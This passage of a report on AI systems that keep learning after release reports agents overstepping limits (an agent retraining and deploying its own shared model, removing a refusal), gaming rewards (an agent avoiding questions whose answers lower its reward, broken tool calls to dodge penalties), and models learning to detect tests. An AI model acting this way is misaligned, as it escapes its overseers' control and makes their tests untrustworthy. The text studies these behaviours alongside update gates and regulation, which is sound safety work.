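Asking the father is better under both reward functions, but the child asks the mother because 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

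Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling swaps each reward function for another according to a fixed rule, without changing the structure of the learning process. For example, it could subtract 1 from both functions whenever the child asks the mother. They also prove that every unriggable process has the same average result as some uninfluenceable one, provided the set of possible environments is large enough.

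They then tried the example in a small grid, where an agent learned by trial and error to collect money (worth 10 to a banker) or a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor). Each step lowered the score by 0.1. When the mother would certainly say "banker", the agent went to ask her before it fetched the money, and scored 9.5. Going straight to the money would have scored 9.9 by the same reward function, but the agent's reward function changed only if it asked.

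When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent never asked them. Without an answer, it gave each career a weight of one half, so it valued fetching the money at half of 10, minus a 0.1 penalty for the one step it took, or 4.9. Asking would have committed it to medicine, for a reward of less than 1. Under the correct reward function, fetching the money scored −0.1.

This agent was a table of expected rewards for 36 possible situations. It had no concept of correction or desire to avoid it, but it still learned by simple trial and error not to ask a question with an unwelcome answer. Composer learned in much the same way to avoid negative rewards by making broken tool calls.

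### Changing the data one learns from

A learner with a fixed reward function can still increase its reward by changing its future data. Suppose a company judges a news recommender by how well it predicts users' clicks. The recommender can raise its score by learning to predict better, or by changing its audience so that clicks are easier to predict, perhaps by driving away users with unusual tastes.

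In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied data shift that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. Such shifts can be desirable, as when a good collision alarm prevents crashes and so changes the data on crashes. They become a problem when a learner improves its score through a shift that its developers didn't want.

Many learners never exploit this opportunity, because their training takes account only of the current step. Krueger and colleagues tested how reliable that protection is with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

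| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperation here stands for investing in one's own future data, so the agent passes the test if it considers only the current reward and defects.

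Under ordinary training, agents almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, a common way to tune a learner's settings. It trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, agents often failed, although the reward was the same and each agent still trained only on its current step.

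Selection explains much of this. An agent that happened to cooperate had a better score when agents were compared, so it was more likely to be copied, and no agent had to plan ahead. One standard learning method failed even without selection, and kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Its successive moves tended to be alike, so it was often cooperating again when it received the higher rewards that followed its earlier cooperation.

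Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Users became more interested in whatever topic the recommender put first, and they used the service more if they liked that topic. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, there was usually only one type of user left. The researchers built these shifts into the simulation, so it doesn't measure how large they are on real platforms. The results do suggest that selection amplifies the shifts, at least among fairly good recommenders, though it did not do so when accuracy was below 60%.

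A company also selects, on a slower cycle, when it trains several versions of a model and keeps the one that live users like best. This selection could favour versions that change their users, even if the company has removed every incentive to do so from each version's training. SEAL's outer loop also selected among the model's outputs, but people had fixed its passages and questions beforehand, so the model could not make them easier.

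Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by rotating the learners among many copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each learner's investment went to the next one. This mostly worked in the simple tests, though some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well in the news simulation.

### An agent that replaced its own model

The AI security lab Irregular has since found a more direct kind of influence. In the experiments in its *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), one copy of an open model powered a coding agent, and another copy of the same model powered an application that the agent had to maintain. The application translated plain requests into "kelp", a query language the researchers had invented, and it initially got none of the test queries right.

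The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. They didn't mention training. The agent could edit the application's code, and it had access to the model's weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new version. It traced the wrong outputs to the shared model, fine-tuned it, and deployed the new version, which then ran the application and would also run future copies of the agent.

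Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application's software. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

The side effects reached every service and agent that used the shared model. Irregular showed that an updated model could absorb sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the source. In another demonstration, the agent's training removed a refusal the model had learned.

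The researchers had given the agent access to everything it needed, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this would happen in an ordinary company. But a self-hosted system can easily have the same structure, and any maintenance worker might receive the same instruction. In effect, the agent made all four update decisions, from choosing the data to releasing the result.

This is almost the reverse of what Omohundro predicted. An agent determined to preserve its goals would have been wary of retraining its successors to fix a translation error. Irregular's agent behaved more like the type that Everitt and colleagues call ignorant, which is indifferent to changes in itself and can make harmful ones by accident. The agent may have treated the model as just another faulty component.

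### Accepting correction or keeping values stable

A system is corrigible if it accepts correction from the people responsible for it, even when they want to change its goals or shut it down. The case for corrigibility is that developers make mistakes and often notice them only after release. OpenAI, for instance, had to withdraw a GPT-4o update because it made the model sycophantic. If the model had resisted changes to its goals, the mistake could have become permanent.

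However, a system that accepts every change will also accept harmful ones. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that an arsonist persuades to burn books. An agent with stable values would reject the suggestion. It might also warn its developers if it noticed that harmless new data was weakening its safety training. A system with no preference about its own values would have no reason to do so. The safety of a corrigible system also depends on who controls it. A thief who copied the weights of a perfectly corrigible model could give it any goal.

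None of the three types of agent that Everitt and colleagues describe both accepts correction and protects its goal from damage. The hedonistic agent corrupts its own goal, the realistic agent defends its goal even when that goal is mistaken, and the ignorant agent doesn't resist correction but doesn't protect its goal from damage either.

Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". The agent's behaviour can influence what people decide, so an agent that gains from an easier goal has an incentive to steer them towards one. Corrigibility is therefore in tension with protection from rigging.

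A thought experiment about an envelope illustrates a possible remedy. An agent that has to maximise whatever reward function is in the envelope in an hour's time can write its own and put it in. If it instead has to maximise the function that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on, writing its own achieves nothing, so the process is uninfluenceable. The drawback is that developers learn a great deal from watching a system run, and the function they would have written without switching it on includes none of those lessons.

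For now, the case for corrigibility seems stronger, because developers can provide much of the stability themselves. They can keep a copy of the old weights, compare each update with it, and reject updates that weaken the model's safety training. These checks will miss some problems, but developers can improve them later. Developers have no comparable remedy for a capable system that has bad values and works to keep them.

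The two aims are also more compatible than they seem. A system could have firm values and openly object to an update that threatened them, but still leave the decision to its developers. It would need to recognise who is entitled to decide, which may be hard when an attacker can impersonate a developer.

The agent in Irregular's experiment followed its instructions and resisted nobody, so corrigibility in the usual sense would not have prevented what happened. The agent also needed to recognise that a request to fix an application did not authorise it to retrain the model. Irregular recommends that organisations control both whether an agent may change a model and how they approve the result.

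## Testing, approving and regulating a system that changes

An organisation that wants to approve each change to a model has to test the new version, and the results apply only to that version.

### How evaluations expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how its imaginary assistant, CodeBot, could stop behaving as it did in tests without anyone attacking it. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for good reasons, and it gets better at exploiting such flaws. Developers, many with legitimate purposes, object when it refuses their requests, and it learns to refuse less. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and behave more cautiously in response. Frequent retesting would reveal the new hacking skills and the weaker refusals, but not the difference between CodeBot's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use.

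Documentation goes out of date too. A model card, the developer's account of a model's abilities and limits, describes the model at one moment. Version names also assume a model that stays the same. "GPT-4-0613" refers to a particular model, but an assistant that learns from every conversation has no obvious point at which it becomes a new version. A developer could create such points by saving a numbered copy every day. According to the Initiative, auditors would also need continuing access to the training data, the updates and the current weights, because they would learn little from a single inspection.

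Liability becomes harder to determine. If, after six months of use, CodeBot writes code that leaks customers' data, the cause could be its original training, something it learned from users, or both. The Initiative points out that liability rules are based on the assumption that someone made an identifiable decision. Although nobody decided to teach CodeBot to write code that leaks data, its developer decided to let it learn from users, and a court could reasonably start with that decision.

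### An update gate, step by step

A developer can make test results meaningful again by letting the system learn in one copy while users work with another. A full update gate would go like this:

1. Freeze a candidate. Save its weights, instructions, tools and stored memory under one version number, and stop all learning in that copy.
2. Test its old abilities, including those that have nothing to do with the update, and look at each one separately.
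3. Test its safety, both on harmful requests and in ordinary conversations.
4. Release it to a small, random share of users and leave the rest on the old version.
5. Compare the two groups, using limits chosen in advance for complaints, errors and refusals.
6. If the candidate crosses a limit, roll back to the old version. Otherwise, release it to everyone.

The trial with real users can reveal faults that are too rare to show up in the earlier tests. If a fault affects one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 50,000 conversations will almost certainly include it, while a test of 500 has about a 5% chance of including it. Someone still has to notice the fault, and users may not complain about one they like, as happened with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

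A short trial can also miss slow effects. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, which is too soon to observe an effect that takes a week to appear. A developer that updates a model this often has to track slow changes across many versions.

Rolling back the weights doesn't undo everything. An agent may have written notes that its older version will keep reading, or sent emails that nobody can retract. The developer should also set aside any training data collected from the faulty version, or the next candidate may learn the same fault.

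### Small losses that add up

Suppose a gate uses 500 questions and the approved model answers 90% of them correctly. Its score has a standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, of:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 0.0134, or 1.34 percentage points

The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is √2 times as large, about 1.9 points. A common rule counts a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, about 3.7 points here. If the gate rejects only candidates that score more than 3.7 points lower, it will usually pass a candidate whose true drop is smaller than that.

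Now suppose that every update costs one point of accuracy. The table shows the chance that the gate rejects a candidate, depending on which older version it uses for comparison:

| Updates | True accuracy | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 87% | 10% | 36% |
| 4 | 86% | 10% | 55% |
| 5 | 85% | 11% | 73% |
| 10 | 80% | 14% | Over 99% |

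A gate that compares each candidate only with the previous version will occasionally reject one. But if the developer trains a replacement that also loses a percentage point of accuracy, the decline continues, and accuracy is down to 70% after twenty released updates. Comparing each candidate with the approved version would probably reveal the loss after four or five updates.

Losses like this do occur. Even with SafeAnchor's protection, a model became slightly less safe with each new subject.

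A larger test helps, but the gate would need about 7,000 questions to have an even chance of catching a one-point loss in a single update. Comparing the two versions question by question, as in Fan and colleagues' paired test, reduces that number.

The approved version isn't always the right standard either. If later updates raise accuracy to 95% and it then falls back to the approved version's 90%, comparing the two shows no loss. A developer could also compare each candidate with the best version so far, and with the previous version to find which update caused the drop.

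### Reusing the same questions

The calculation assumes that no one involved has seen the questions before. A developer who tests every update on the same 500 questions gradually selects models that happen to do well on them.

Suppose the developer trains twenty candidates that are exactly as good as the approved model and keeps the one with the highest score. If their errors are independent, that candidate will score about 92.5% on average, although its true accuracy is still 90%. Even a candidate that had become two points worse might score slightly higher than the approved model because it was the luckiest of twenty.

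A system that learns from its conversations can also learn from its tests, because the test questions are conversations. The Oxford Martin Initiative warns that continuous evaluation could teach a model to pass evaluations rather than to be safe. Freezing the system stops it from learning during the test, but the developer also has to keep the questions and answers out of later training data.

One remedy is to write a large bank of questions, draw a new sample for each update, and tell the people or software training the model only whether it passed. Because the questions change, the approved version has to answer each new sample too, for comparison, so the developer must keep that version usable for as long as its successors are in use.

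### Learning without changing the released file

Benchmark reports, safety reviews and approvals all refer to one particular file of weights, and ordinary fine-tuning produces a different file. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu et al., 2026) presents a method meant to avoid some of the disruption that updates cause by teaching a model new facts without changing the released file.

The method takes advantage of rounding. To save memory, developers often release models whose weights have been converted to 4-bit form, a process called quantization. Each weight is stored as one of 16 codes, and a block of weights shares a scale that converts the codes into numbers. A range of values rounds to the same code. Liu and colleagues call this range a cell, and their method moves the weights only within their cells.

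Suppose, for example, that the two-weight model's weights can be stored only as multiples of 0.5, so that everything between 0.25 and 0.75 rounds to 0.5. After task A, the stored weights are (0.5, 0.5). Training can move the weights in use to (0.3, 0.7), which still round to (0.5, 0.5). The answer to task A is still 1, while the answer to task B improves from 0.5 to 0.3, closer to the correct answer of 0. The differences, −0.2 and +0.2, go into a separate file, and subtracting them restores the released model.

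In the real method, each weight in use is:

weight in use = released weight + M × tanh(s × trained value)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the weight can never move by more than M, which is set to keep the weight inside its cell. The number s controls how quickly the weight approaches that limit.

Liu and colleagues prove that no sequence of gradient steps can take a weight out of its cell, so rounding with the original scales always returns the original codes. The proof assumes the computer stores the numbers precisely enough, which they check before training. The guarantee almost always held in practice, but in each of two long runs, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell at the sixth update.

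In tests on published versions of Qwen3 and Gemma models, the method taught 83% to 99% of a collection of real facts. After five later updates, a model retained only 19.3% of its first task without replay, compared with 84.8% when it rehearsed samples of the earlier material.

The room inside the cells also runs out. The operator can then round the current weights to new codes and start again from a new file, which Liu and colleagues treat as a major version. Doing this five times lowered scores on four general tests by an average of 0.8 points each time. With replay and a new file after every second task, a model with 8 billion weights kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on each task. But it became worse at learning. In one run, its score immediately after training on a task fell from 0.761 for the first task to 0.376 for the last.

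A model's behaviour can change even when its stored codes do not. The two-weight model gave a different answer to task B although its stored file was the same. Liu and colleagues call the updated model "a different function" and don't claim that tests of the released model still apply to it. In the six-task run, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by 13.7 points. Of these, 8.2 were lost after the first task, before any code had changed. Liu and colleagues also took an update whose training had gone badly wrong and forced every weight back into its cell. The model's perplexity was still about 2 million, so its predictions were useless.

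Developers therefore still have to test each update, but the method guarantees an exact rollback and keeps the approved version available for comparison.

### Drift limits, logs and separate parts

The Oxford Martin Initiative lists several other possible safeguards, none of them fully developed. One is a drift limit, in which a developer sets a maximum distance between the current model and the approved one, and retests the model if it exceeds that distance.

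Choosing what to measure is difficult. *In-Cell Learning* limits the movement of every weight, but a model within those limits can still be useless. KL divergence measures behaviour more directly, but an average can hide a rare change. Suppose a model's refusal rate for one kind of harmful request falls from 99% to 1%. The divergence on those requests is 4.5 nats. If they make up one in 10,000 prompts, they add only 0.00045 nats to the average, so the developer needs a separate limit for safety prompts.

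A drift limit also applies equally to good and bad changes. A flu model that has correctly adapted to a mutated virus may be very different from the approved version. The limit makes more sense as a trigger for testing than as a ban on further change.

Update logs are simpler and more clearly worth having. If a log records the starting version, data and settings for each update, the developer can return to the last good version and repeat the training without the suspect data. The log could also help establish who was responsible for a fault. But knowing what a model trained on may not reveal what it learned, and a log containing users' conversations is a privacy risk. The log also has to cover every way a model can change, including when an agent retrains it on its own initiative, as in Irregular's experiment.

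The Initiative also suggests splitting a system into a stable part, which holds its safety behaviour, and a changeable part, which learns. Adapters already allow something similar. Such a division makes new learning easy to remove, but users interact with both parts at once. Tests of the stable part alone would have missed the decline in safety that memories caused in agents with frozen weights.

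A more ambitious idea is to check the mechanisms inside the network. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produce refusals, for example, they could inspect those features after every update and perhaps detect damage before the model's behaviour changed. But existing methods mostly analyse a fixed model, and the Initiative acknowledges that no mature method can follow such features through training. The features might also remain intact while the rest of the network stops responding to them, much as *When Safety Routing Breaks* suggests.

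### Approving changes in advance: the FDA

In the United States, the maker of a medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve some future changes along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains the process for devices that use AI. The maker submits a plan describing the changes and, if the FDA authorises it, can make them without a new submission for each one. According to The National Law Review, the guidance covers changes that people make and changes that software makes automatically by continuous learning.

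A plan has three parts. For an imaginary flu model, they might contain the following:

| Part of the plan | Flu model |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the model every October on laboratory-confirmed cases from the same hospitals |
| Modification protocol | Test it on 2,000 new patients, and release it only if it detects at least 90% of flu cases in every age group |
| Impact assessment | The data include few infants, so the model may miss flu in them; doctors will continue to send infants' samples to the laboratory |

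This is much like an update gate, except that a regulator examines the tests before the developer needs them.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and noted in an action plan the following year that its maker had used a predetermined change control plan for future modifications.

According to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), changes made under the plan must stay within the device's intended use, and a change that falls outside the plan or fails its acceptance criteria needs a new submission. The FDA's guidance is not legally binding.

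The FDA also addresses gradual decline. Many devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker compares a new device with one already legally on sale. If the older device has changed under a plan, the maker must use the version from before those changes, according to FDA text quoted by RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals. A changed version can become the standard for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

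### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has similar rules for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and some medical devices. Before these systems go on the market, they must pass a conformity assessment, which checks whether they meet the Act's requirements. For hiring and most other uses outside regulated products, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

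Under the European Union's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024), a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) says that changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider predetermined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

Article 15(4) covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect the data it later learns from. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and address any loops that remain. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring tool biased against one group of applicants. Fewer of them get jobs, and the bias can grow if the tool retrains on its own results.

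The rule addresses bias, which is only part of the problem. A news recommender that makes its audience easier to predict, or an assistant that gradually stops refusing, may not count as biased under the rule. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to remain accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle, which might cover some of these cases.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The assessment under Article 43 checks those requirements, so in practice it is delayed too.

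The rules apply to a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This could give companies a reason to release learning systems early and then argue that what the systems learn does not change their design.

The law is also unclear about the trial stage of an update gate. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose series had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, points out that the Act exempts research and testing before release but not testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a regulated procedure for such tests. There seems to be no equivalent for general-purpose models, although their developers routinely test new versions on a random share of users.

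### Changes nobody foresaw

American and European rules both make planned changes easier, but they handle other changes somewhat differently:

| Type of change | FDA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| In the plan and within its limits | No new submission | No new assessment |
| Not foreseen | New submission | New assessment if it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose |

A planned update that has an unexpected effect is a harder case. Suppose a hiring tool retrains every month on recent applications, as its provider said it would, and unexpectedly becomes less accurate for older applicants. Because Article 43(4) refers to changes in the system "and its performance", describing the training method in advance is probably not enough. CERRE similarly concludes that learned changes must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment.

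Providers decide how wide to make those limits. A narrow plan could require frequent reassessment, while a very broad one could cover almost anything the system might learn. In the Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a group of practitioners criticizes the definition of a substantial modification as vague. The Commission has to publish guidelines on the definition and was still working on them in June 2026.

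Even a new assessment might miss the damage. CERRE notes that under general EU product rules, a manufacturer doesn't have to retest aspects of a product that a modification hasn't affected. That makes sense for a machine with a new motor, but it is hard to know which aspects of a neural network an update has left unchanged. A developer who had trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical questions, for example, might have seen no reason to test its refusals again.

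Changing one system can also affect another. In CERRE's imaginary hospital, one AI model estimates how risky surgery will be for each patient, and another uses this estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The maker of the first model retrains it on data from more recent patients, as its approved plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But its risk scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though it has not changed. Both makers could follow their own plans correctly, and only testing the two systems together would reveal the problem.

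Under either set of rules, a change can trigger a new review only if someone notices it. The EU will therefore also require providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, and the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

General-purpose assistants fit these rules poorly. CERRE notes that the test for a substantial modification compares a system with the version that passed its first assessment, and a general-purpose system has usually not had one. A company that builds a recruiting tool on a chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must have the tool assessed. If its staff only use the chatbot to summarise and compare applicants' CVs, it is unclear whether the same rules apply, and an update to the chatbot could change those comparisons without a new review.
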